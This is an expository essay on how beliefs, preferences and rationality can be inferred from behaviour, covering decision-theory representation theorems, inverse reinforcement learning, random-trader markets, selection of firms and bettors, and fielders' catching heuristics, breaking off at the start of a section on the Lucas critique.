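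Giving her evidence doesn't necessarily show which reading is right. Suppose she sees a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before sun. Her probability of rain rises to 67% on the 50% reading and to 89% on the 80% reading, but both readings predict that she will now value the rain bet twice as much as the sun bet. The readings make different predictions if she moves to a town where she accepts that it rains on exactly half the days. The 50% reading predicts that she will still be indifferent, while the 80% reading predicts that she will prefer to bet on sun. But to use this test, the observer must already know what she believes about the new town, which is the kind of thing the observer was trying to infer.

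State-dependent utility can lead an observer to infer the wrong beliefs from someone's choices. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. Someone who applied Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. One could try to avoid this by including her fate in the outcome, but Savage's theorem needs preferences over all acts, so the man would have to rank acts that give him "she survives and I win £100" in the state where she dies.

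### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Even if an outcome has the same utility in every state, the probabilities we infer depend on how we assume the agent combines them with utilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility framework.

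For example, suppose the walker's degree of belief is 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain. These add up to 0.52 rather than 1, so they are not probabilities. But if she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and taking the umbrella still comes to 5 and leaving it to 4. Zynda concludes that being representable as having subjective probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them.

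The two readings of the bets on rain and sun made different predictions about the new town. But the walker with squared beliefs behaves like the ordinary one everywhere, as long as her beliefs always change to match, so it is unclear whether the two differ at all. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, which builds on Zynda's example, examines when such alternatives are different psychological models and when they are only notational variants. The answer depends on what the attributed beliefs and utilities are supposed to be.

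Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems neither explain what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the norms of rational belief and choice, though philosophers have used them for both. Among other things, they criticize the assumption that the probability constructed from an agent's preferences matches her actual degrees of belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that nothing in the theorems shows that the two match. He therefore starts with a probability function instead and uses it to work out which preferences are rational.

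A defender could answer that the theorems *define* belief and utility, so the inferred beliefs and utilities can't differ from the agent's actual ones. But this weakens the conclusion of the inference. Aumann's husband would then "believe" by definition that his wife will probably survive, even if he had accepted the surgeon's figures. Savage's theorem also applies only to an agent who satisfies its axioms, and an observer who has seen a few dozen choices can't know that the agent satisfies them for every possible act.

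### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a program to learn a task from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse* reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists do something very similar in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two together.

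Both fields usually describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states. In each state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Since real people don't always make the same choice in the same situation, a common assumption is that better actions are only more likely:

$\pi(a|s) = \dfrac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$

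Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including expected later rewards, and σ is the amount of noise.

Google researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, with a model of 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. In another of their examples, economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences to simulate a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol. The simulations suggested that most Danes would be better off. Because Denmark's car tax had varied little, the economists could not simply extrapolate from earlier changes, and the model's fit to past data is a weak test of the simulated results.

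Many rewards produce the same behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel to an office, and ignore discounting. If we give it 3 extra points when it enters a certain corridor and take 3 away when it leaves, the total for each complete route is unchanged, and so is the best route. More generally, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

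$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$

The additions cancel over time, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 proof by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that this is essentially the only ambiguity, under standard assumptions about noise, if the observer knows the discount factor and how actions lead to new states. No amount of data on the same expert's behaviour in the same environment removes it.

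*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment where the observer inferred it. In a new environment, it may not be harmless. Suppose the robot turns left at a junction because the office is on the left. A reward for reaching the office and a reward for turning left explain this equally well. If the office moves to the right, a robot trained on the reward for turning left goes the wrong way. Watching the original robot with the office in each location would show which of the two rewards explains its behavior, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity.

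They also find that even a mild error in the observer's assumptions about the discount factor or the effects of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize 100 steps later, the prize must be worth about 2.7 to it. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 would infer that the prize is worth about 169. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), extends the analysis to agents who discount the future non-exponentially, as people often do.

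A wrong assumption about the agent's beliefs can be just as misleading. A commuter who wrongly thinks a tunnel is closed will never drive through it, and a program that assumes she knows it is open may infer that she dislikes tunnels. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints in this way. The program would still predict her route correctly until she learned that the tunnel was open.

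*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that roughly preserves how the agents respond to one another, rather than the true reward, and finds that even this can be impossible if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies. Other work chooses among the candidate rewards by treating them all as equally likely, but *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that this favours some behaviours over others. For example, the left road at a junction might lead to one village and the right road to two. If the three villages are equally likely to be the most rewarding, there is a two-thirds probability that turning right is best, before the observer has seen anyone drive.

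### Maximisers and minimisers

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is at least roughly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

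A woman who always orders tea rather than coffee may like tea and be a perfect maximiser, or she may hate tea and be a perfect *minimiser*, who always picks what she likes least. A perfect maximiser of a utility function R and a perfect minimiser of −R make the same choices. Both descriptions give the same predictions for every café, so watching her in new conditions won't help us tell which is right, unlike watching the robot in a new building. A friend who wants to please her needs to know, because he should bring tea if she likes it and coffee if she hates tea.

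The story about hating tea is about as simple as the ordinary one, at least by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Turning a planner and reward into their negatives takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two descriptions are about the same length. They also find other simple descriptions that nobody would accept. In one, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. They prove that descriptions like this are among the simplest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

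Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible descriptions of people are more complex than absurd ones, because a sensible description has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more strongly for chocolate than for wine. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, preferring simple explanations favours the absurd ones. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They suggest that shared assumptions of this kind are why people generally agree about what others want.

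Asking the woman what she likes doesn't answer the argument, since speech is behaviour and a perfect minimiser might lie. But the argument is only about what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it leaves open whether knowledge of *how* she chooses, from psychology or neuroscience, could make it less credible that she is a minimiser.

Beliefs can remain hidden even if the observer knows the goal and can assume that the agent is good at reaching it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. They assume that it has a world model, an internal representation from which it could predict the effects of its actions, and that its predictions are correct for the patients it normally treats. They then construct two world models that agree on all the data. On both,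 A works for two patients in five and B for three in five. But the models disagree about patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug:

| | A works for | B works for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model 1 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| World model 2 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with world model 1 would give these patients B, and one with world model 2 would give them A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after such a change, and in this case the observer can't rule out either one.

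A simpler problem is that when choices have only two options, different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone sees some evidence and has to guess which of two urns it came from. Bayes' rule gives urn A a probability of 0.7, but she is overconfident and puts it at 0.9. She guesses A either way. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that a continuum of non-Bayesian beliefs leads to the best possible guesses. If people choose noisily, the pattern of their mistakes can in principle reveal their beliefs, but only given a model of the noise. Even then, Bayesian and non-Bayesian beliefs can be hard to tell apart in practice. The problem also affects choice tests on language models.

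### When a good fit is cheap

Consistency constrains choices only once we have decided which outcomes count as the same. Omar took his umbrella one morning at a 60% chance of rain and left it at home another morning at 70%, and no fixed utilities fit both choices. But suppose the first morning was a Monday and the second a Tuesday, and we count carrying an umbrella on each day as a different outcome. If carrying it is worth 5 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, with getting wet still at 0 and free hands at 10, Omar maximises expected utility on both days. Similarly, the woman's purchases stop violating GARP if we count this week's apples and last week's apples as different goods.

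If any reward function is allowed, any behaviour can be described as optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for everything else. An agent that walks in circles then maximises its reward, as does one that builds bridges. Such a reward fits past choices but doesn't predict new ones, just as utilities fitted to Omar's choices on Monday and Tuesday don't predict what he will choose on Wednesday.

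In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That rules out splitting outcomes by the day of the week unless the day gives Omar some reason to care. But an observer then has to judge what is rational before testing whether the agent's choices are consistent.

A more practical approach is to measure how much of the possible data a theory could not fit. In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten suggested measuring the share of possible data that a theory could explain exactly. On this measure, GARP is very permissive with the two budgets from the fruit example, since random buyers pass eight times in nine. But many theories have adjustable parameters and almost never fit data exactly, even if they can fit nearly any data closely. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's *How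 Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore measures how closely a theory can fit invented data.

They apply this to an experiment in which people stated how much certain money was as good to them as various lotteries. The theory they test is cumulative prospect theory, which resembles expected utility but lets people give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. Their version has three parameters, one for how the value of money curves and two for how people distort probabilities. To calculate its *restrictiveness*, they

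1. invent random answers to 25 lotteries, subject to basic conditions such as that more money is never worse,
2. fit the theory to these answers as closely as possible, and divide the error that remains by the error of a naive rule that values each lottery at its average payout,
3. repeat this for 100 sets of invented answers and take the average.

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and a theory that never beats the naive rule scores 1. The researchers compare this score with the theory's *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that it achieves on the real answers. The naive rule has an error of 98.32, prospect theory 63.75, and the best achievable prediction 61.87, so prospect theory's completeness is 34.57/36.45, or 0.95. The researchers calculated these errors on answers they had not used for fitting, so prospect theory succeeded on new data from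 the same conditions.

| Version of the theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Probability distortion only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Curved value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full theory's completeness of 0.95 is less impressive given that it averages 0.71 on random answers. Dropping the curved value of money lowers completeness by only 0.04 and makes the theory much more restrictive, so Fudenberg and colleagues think the version with only probability distortion is the better model. Expected utility rules out far more but predicts poorly here. The exact scores depend on how the researchers generate the random answers. With slightly different random distributions, the full theory's restrictiveness varied between 0.17 and 0.41. It was 0.50 for lotteries with three possible prizes.

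Counting parameters would not have shown this. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a model in which people playing an unfamiliar game differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The model fits most invented data badly but real data much better, which suggests that it captures a regularity in how people play.

These scores use the parameters that best fit each theory to the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that economists don't really hold theories with the parameters left open, because earlier research has already suggested plausible values. She draws parameters from a distribution based on a meta-analysis instead of fitting them to the experiment. With these parameters, prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85%. A third theory, in which people especially dislike disappointing results, keeps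 only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting.

Einsiedler also finds that the theories' formulas rule out little conceivable behaviour, but that restricting the parameters to plausible values rules out most of the rest. That answers part of the complaint that prospect theory is too flexible, at least for economists who commit to parameter values in advance. Expected utility's 85% is less impressive given that its completeness was only 0.18 to begin with in Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis of the same experiment.

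## How processes without reasoning produce rational-looking behaviour

Ruth chose her umbrella consistently without thinking about the weather, but the neighbour she copied had read the forecast. Behaviour can also look rational when nobody has reasoned at all. In the simplest case, the only requirement is that people can't spend more than they have.

### Shoppers who choose at random

The economist Gary Becker described this case in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose shoppers divide an income of I between two goods by picking a random point on their budget line, with every point equally likely. If the first good costs p, the most a shopper can buy is I/p units. Her purchase is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to I/p, so on average shoppers buy half the maximum:

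$\bar{x} = \dfrac{I}{2p}$

If shoppers each have an income of 100 and choose at random how much of a good to buy, with every amount they can afford equally likely, they buy between 0 and 10 units at a price of 10, and 5 on average. If the price rises to 20, they can afford at most 5 units, and the average drops to 2.5. Nobody could predict what a single shopper will buy, but the average of 10,000 shoppers would almost always be within 0.1 of these figures. The demand curve therefore slopes downwards, even though none of the shoppers cares about the price.

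Some of the drop happens because the price rise makes the shoppers poorer. Economists remove this effect by imagining that the shoppers receive enough extra income to buy what they bought before. If the second good costs 10, the average shopper originally bought 5 units of each good, which would cost 150 at the new prices. With 150 to spend, random shoppers buy an average of 3.75 units of the first good and 7.5 of the second. They still buy less of the good whose price rose, which is all that economic theory requires of a rational shopper. Without the extra income, the theory even allows a very poor family to buy *more* bread when bread becomes more expensive, because they can no longer afford meat.

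The shoppers don't have to be equally likely to pick every point. Peck (2006) lets them spend a random share of their income on the good and shows that average demand is the mean share times income divided by price, whatever the distribution of shares. A single rational consumer with a suitable utility function would buy the same amount. In Becker's case, where the mean share is a half, the function is √(xy) for x units of one good and y of the other.

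An economist who had only market totals could therefore fit this utility function to past sales and correctly predict average sales after prices and incomes changed. This would be the third kind of predictive success, although no shopper has any preference between the goods. She would quickly discover this from the records of one shopper, who might buy nine units one week and one the next at the same prices.

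Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". But Sundstrom (2014) cautions that a downward-sloping demand curve doesn't mean the market allocates goods efficiently. Suppose half the shoppers love apples and hate pears, the other half have the opposite tastes, and all of them fill their baskets at random. The demand curves would still slope downward, but most people could do better by swapping fruit with each other.

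The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't really eliminated rationality. Kirzner pointed out that Becker's consumers take prices as given, but somebody has to set those prices, and if half the apples are left on the shelf, somebody has to notice and charge less (recounted in Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*).

*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random buyers as the alternative to rational choice. It argues that the as-if defence is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how economists design these experiments.

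### Traders who bid at random

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder applied Becker's idea to a market in which the traders set the prices themselves. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices whenever they like. Each new bid must exceed the highest bid so far, and each new asking price must be below the lowest asking price so far. A trade takes place as soon as a bid is at least as high as an asking price.

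*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's experiment, in which each market had 12 traders. Each buyer was told what every unit was worth to her and each seller what every unit cost him, and nobody knew anyone else's figures. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and "zero-intelligence" programs, which picked whole numbers between 1 and 200 at random, in others. The unconstrained programs could bid or ask any of these numbers. The constrained programs could not bid more than a unit was worth to them or ask less than it cost. Gode and Sunder ran all three groups in five markets with different supply and demand, and measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest gains possible.

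Constrained programs and humans both reached efficiencies close to 99%. Unconstrained programs reached no more than about 90%, and their prices did not converge.

A small example from *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) helps explain these results. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which gives 24 − 9 = 15. If all five units are traded, the total gain is only 30 − 25 = 5, or 33% of the maximum, no matter who trades with whom. Unconstrained programs tend to trade too much in this way, because nothing stops the buyer who values a unit at 2 from paying 9 for it.

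Forbidding losses does not by itself ensure a large total gain. The buyer at 10 could still trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, and the total gain would again be 5. The auction makes this unlikely because only the highest bid stands. A constrained buyer who values a unit at 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, while one who values it at 2 bids between 0 and 2. If each makes one bid, the first buyer's is higher nine times in ten. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs therefore tend to trade first, even though none of them is trying to.

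Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes, and concluded that the high efficiency came mainly from the market's rules. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no real market could impose it. A buyer with 20 to spend can pay 15 for something worth only 10 to her. To prevent this, the organisers would have to find out what the goods are worth to her, search her and confiscate any money above that amount. The ban is therefore an assumption about traders' behaviour, that they never accept a trade that makes them worse off. Tubaro also concludes that the programs have more than zero intelligence, though much less than a maximiser.

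I think this criticism is right, so the experiment doesn't show that markets work well whatever traders do. But the programs still don't make reasoned choices. A constrained program only picks a random number within a limit, without representing what it is buying or why.

The random programs are also much worse at predicting prices than at predicting efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat simulated 150 trading periods with constrained programs. The standard deviation of prices within a period had a median of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. The programs' prices may get closer to equilibrium towards the end of a period, but they start swinging again in the next. The median was 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier bids and trades which prices others would accept.

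Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can differ a lot from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not symmetric. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers, and every unit costs 50 to supply. Competition among real sellers should push the price down to about 50. Constrained random sellers never ask for less than 50 and often ask for more, so the average price must be above 50. Cliff and Bruten argue that Gode and Sunder's prices came close to equilibrium because of the particular markets Gode and Sunder chose. Cliff and Bruten's "zero-intelligence-plus" programs, which adjust their profit margins by a simple learning rule, came significantly closer to the human data.

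Random trading can explain some behaviour that looks strategic. In earlier experiments, price ceilings changed trading even when they were high enough to allow the equilibrium price. Researchers thought human traders were changing their strategies in response. Gode and Sunder reported in 2004 that five of the seven known effects of such ceilings also appear with programs that trade at random and have no strategies to change. Ladley adds that such a ceiling has no effect on prices if it is introduced after human traders have settled at the equilibrium. The random programs can't reproduce this because they never settle.

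Random orders can also reproduce some features of real financial markets. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tested a model of randomly placed orders on London Stock Exchange data. The model explained 96% of the variance in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

### Firms that survive

Competition can make a group of firms look rational by removing those that do badly. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which Friedman cites as close in spirit to his own example of the leaves. Alchian starts from the fact that managers don't know the future. Each action has a range of possible profits, so a manager can't decide what to do just by aiming to maximise profit. But some firms still make money while others lose it, and the losers eventually close, however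 carefully they planned.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that only the travellers on that road will still be driving after a day, although none of them knew where the petrol was. If someone moved the stations to another road, she could predict that, among later travellers, only those on the new road would keep going. Alchian thought economists could predict the effects of changes in costs or wages in the same way, by asking what kinds of firm the new conditions favour. He also expected firms to imitate successful rivals and to experiment, which would speed up the change.

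Friedman argues that firms far from maximum returns would probably not survive, while firms that happen to behave like maximisers gain the resources to expand. He thinks economists can therefore accept the hypothesis that firms act as if they maximised returns, largely because it sums up the conditions for survival. But a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, and how close survivors come to that maximum depends on how good their rivals are.

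The economist Sidney Winter examined what selection would need in order to work in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Firms must keep behaving in the same way. If a firm sets its price by tossing a coin every year, we can't predict next year's result from this year's, and letting the firm grow won't make good pricing more common. Animals pass on genes, and firms would need something similar, such as lasting habits or rules. Successful firms must also use their profits to expand, but a family that owns a very profitable restaurant may prefer long holidays to opening a second one.

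Selection also works only on the kinds of firm that exist. If nobody has thought of the most profitable way to run a bakery, the second-best way may prevail. New firms keep entering with untested ideas, and conditions may change before the worst firms have closed. At any time, then, the market may contain many firms that are far from maximising profit.

The most important objection for Friedman concerns firms whose rules work well only under present conditions. Suppose a firm always charges its unit cost plus 50%, much like the managers in the surveys who said they priced from average cost. If buyers respond to price in such a way that sales are proportional to $p^{-3}$, the profit at a unit cost of c is proportional to

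$(p - c)\,p^{-3}$

and the most profitable price is 1.5c. The firm's rule is therefore perfect, and it remains perfect if a tax or a wage rise increases c. An economist who modelled the firm as a maximiser would predict its response to every change in costs. Now suppose a new substitute leaves the firm with a smaller group of loyal customers, and sales become proportional to $p^{-2}$. A maximiser would charge 2c. This firm goes on charging 1.5c and earns about 11% less than it could.

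Competition may eventually replace the rule, but economists usually want to know what will happen next year. Richard Nelson and Winter later argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that selection tests a firm's routines only in conditions that have occurred, so there is no reason to expect the same routines to be the best response to new conditions.

### Bettors who survive

Selection should work best in financial markets, where money passes directly from traders who are wrong to traders who are right. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), as did Alvaro Sandroni in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000).

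Suppose Ann and Bob bet on repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Ann believes the probability is 0.6, and Bob believes it is 0.5. In every round, they each put all their money into a common pool, splitting their stake between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. This is the best way to bet for someone who values money logarithmically. They then divide the pool in proportion to their bets on the side that came up.

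When the coin lands heads, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio per round is therefore

$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$

After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's has grown by a factor of $e^{2.01}$, or about 7.5. The odds also become more accurate. If Ann and Bob start with equal wealth, 55% of the pool is on heads in the first round, and about 59% after 100 rounds. The odds shift because Ann has more of the money to bet with, and neither bettor has changed their mind. An observer who saw only the odds might still think that the bettors were learning about the coin.

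Luck can hide the effect for a long time. Bob has an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

Ann's advantage also depends on how much she and Bob save. If she spends 3% of her wealth every round and Bob spends nothing, she loses about 0.030 in log wealth through spending and gains only 0.020 through betting, so Bob ends up with nearly all the wealth. Sandroni's result therefore compares traders who are equally patient. It also requires *complete* markets, in which people can trade on every event they disagree about. Without them, Ann may have no way to profit from being right. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive in incomplete markets and even drive out traders with more accurate beliefs. For example, people who are too optimistic about an investment may save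 more to buy it.

Traders who have accurate beliefs and maximise expected utility can still be driven out of a market. Suppose Clara also believes, correctly, that the probability of heads is 0.6, but she cares only about her expected wealth. When 55% of the pool is on heads, each pound bet on heads returns £1.09 on average, and each pound bet on tails returns 89p. She therefore bets everything on heads in every round, and loses it all the first time the coin lands tails. Her chance of lasting ten rounds is 0.6%. Blume and Easley's 1992 paper shows more generally that markets can favour rules that no maximiser would use over rules that some maximisers do use. The later results avoid this problem because they apply only to traders who maximise expected utility, dread ruin and plan their saving over the long run. These results concern whose beliefs survive among maximisers, so they can't explain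 why people maximise in the first place.

A trader's winnings also don't depend on where an accurate belief came from. Ann would make the same bets and win the same amount whether she had examined a thousand earlier tosses or picked 0.6 because six is her lucky number. If a hundred people drew their beliefs from a hat, nearly all the money would eventually go to whoever had drawn the number closest to 0.6. Similarly, natural selection can make an animal's alarm call reliable without giving the animal any evidence to weigh. Surviving in a market is some evidence that a trader's beliefs are accurate, but it is evidence that they are justified only if well-founded beliefs are more common than lucky guesses among accurate traders.

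### Catching a ball

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a high ball behaves as if he had solved the equations for its path. The catcher, like Friedman's billiard player, might not know any mechanics. A simple rule can produce the same catch, and researchers have tested whether fielders use it.

The simplest version is called the *gaze heuristic*. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder keeps her eyes on it and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. The slope of her line of sight is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her. If that slope stays constant while the height falls to zero, the distance must also fall to zero, so she and the ball arrive together. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its spin or the wind.

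A version that works from the moment of the hit comes from the physicist Seville Chapman, who published it in 1968. The fielder runs so that the slope of her line of sight rises at a steady rate. Take a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the bat, ignore air resistance, and round gravity to 10 metres per second per second. A fielder who starts 50 metres from the bat sees the following slopes:

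| Seconds after the hit | If she stands still | If she runs back at 2.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

If the fielder stands still, the slope of her line of sight to the ball rises faster and faster, which means that the ball will go over her head and she should run back. If the slope rose more and more slowly, the ball would drop in front of her and she should run forward. When she runs back at 2.5 metres per second, the slope rises steadily, by 0.4 every second, and she reaches the landing point just as the ball does.

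The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders running to catch balls. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* (1996) reports that the fielders ran at speeds that kept the slope of their line of sight to the ball rising steadily. They ran through the landing point just as the ball arrived, rather than waiting there for it. A fielder who could calculate the landing point would have no reason to time her run this way, because she could sprint there and wait.

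The two explanations also predict different paths when the ball goes to one side. Someone who knows where it will land should run there in a straight line. In 1995, Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser filmed outfielders chasing such balls and found that they ran along slightly curved paths. They proposed a different rule, in which the fielder moves so that the ball seems to rise along a straight line. Shaffer and colleagues later strapped small cameras to dogs' heads and reported that the dogs used a similar rule to catch Frisbees.

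Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren compared these ideas in 2009 by having experienced players catch virtual balls, which let the researchers change a ball's flight in physically impossible ways. The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule better than McBeath and colleagues' rule, and did not fit a calculation of the landing point. Researchers still disagree about which rule fielders use, especially for balls that go to one side, but there is strong evidence that fielders don't calculate the landing point.

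Asking fielders how they catch a ball would not have settled which method they use. In 2010 Nick Reed, McLeod and Dienes reported that most people can't describe how the angle of their gaze changes during a catch. Some confidently chose descriptions that would have made a catch impossible. This supports Friedman's distrust of people's accounts of their own methods. But the researchers still learned a lot about the method by studying how fielders move. Friedman would have considered that evidence irrelevant if the aim was only to predict catches.

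Simple rules can also beat calculation in markets. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) describes a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in which more than 30 trading programs competed for $10,000 in prizes. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, waited while the others bargained and stepped in when bids and asking prices were close together, when an offer was especially cheap, or when time was running out. It beat programs that made statistical forecasts or explicitly optimised. However, it did badly against copies of itself, because each copy waited for another program to bargain.

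Cliff also reports a 2001 experiment at IBM in which programs traded against people. One program estimated the probability that others would accept each price and chose the price with the highest expected gain. The other was a version of zero-intelligence-plus, which only adjusts its profit margin up or down. On a scale where 1 is roughly what a trader would earn at equilibrium prices, the first program averaged 1.023, the second 1.030 and the humans 0.876. There were too few trials to tell which program was better, but both beat the humans. An observer who took high earnings as a sign of reasoning would have ranked the traders wrongly.

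### Does the support still come from prediction?

Defenders of as-if models can accept all of these examples, because they never claimed that shoppers, firms or fielders calculate anything. Selection and learning also give them something they lacked, a reason to expect the model to keep working. The surviving firms should price well if bad pricing bankrupts firms, and fielders who practise for years should end up where the ball lands.

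These explanations also imply that the model should work better for experienced traders than for beginners, and better for repeated decisions than for one-time decisions such as choosing a pension. It should work badly for a firm that a government protects from bankruptcy. Some evidence supports the prediction about experience. List and Millimet, in *The Market*, used field experiments with more than 800 people and found that market experience makes preferences more consistent. If consistency comes from experience, an economist should hesitate to assume it in people who have never traded.

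Friedman would probably say that support from selection is still support from prediction, because selection, like the ordinary explanation of where leaves grow, has survived tests on many other phenomena. I think he would be partly right, since scientists do test theories of selection and learning by their predictions. But these predictions are no longer only about prices and quantities. To know whether selection supports the model in a particular industry, an economist has to find out whether unprofitable firms close, profitable ones expand, and firms keep the same rules from year to year. She may also need to ask managers how they set prices, because a firm that sets its price by adding 50% to its costs will respond like a maximiser to a tax but not to a change in demand. Friedman treated such facts about managers as irrelevant to testing the theory.

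Explaining how an agent produces rational-looking behaviour can make the agent look less rational while giving us more reason to trust a model that treats it as rational. Studies of fielders give us good reason to expect that they will reach most catchable balls, even in wind they have never played in, but are also our best evidence that fielders don't work out where the ball will land. Selection could have favoured people who reason, and in some tasks it probably has. Showing this in a particular case requires evidence, such as the path a fielder takes to the ball, that distinguishes reasoning from a rule that would have worked just as well.

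## Why accurate models can fail when conditions change

The model of Ruth's choices correctly predicted whether she would take her umbrella until the neighbour she was copying moved away. By the early 1970s, governments were relying on far larger models, with equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. These models had a good record of forecasting the economy a few quarters ahead. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this record was no reason to trust their predictions about the effects of a new policy.

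### The Lucas critique

Suppose output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

$y = 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. For years inflation has varied unpredictably around an average of 2%, so people always expect 2%. An economist who ignores expectations and plots output against inflation will find the line

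$y = 0.5\pi - 1$

This line fits the past perfectly, and it will predict next year's output just as well if inflation keeps behaving as before. It also implies that a government can permanently raise output by 1.5% by raising inflation to 5%. But once people expect 5% inflation, it no longer surprises them, and the gain in output is zero.

How soon the gain disappears depends on how people form their expectations:

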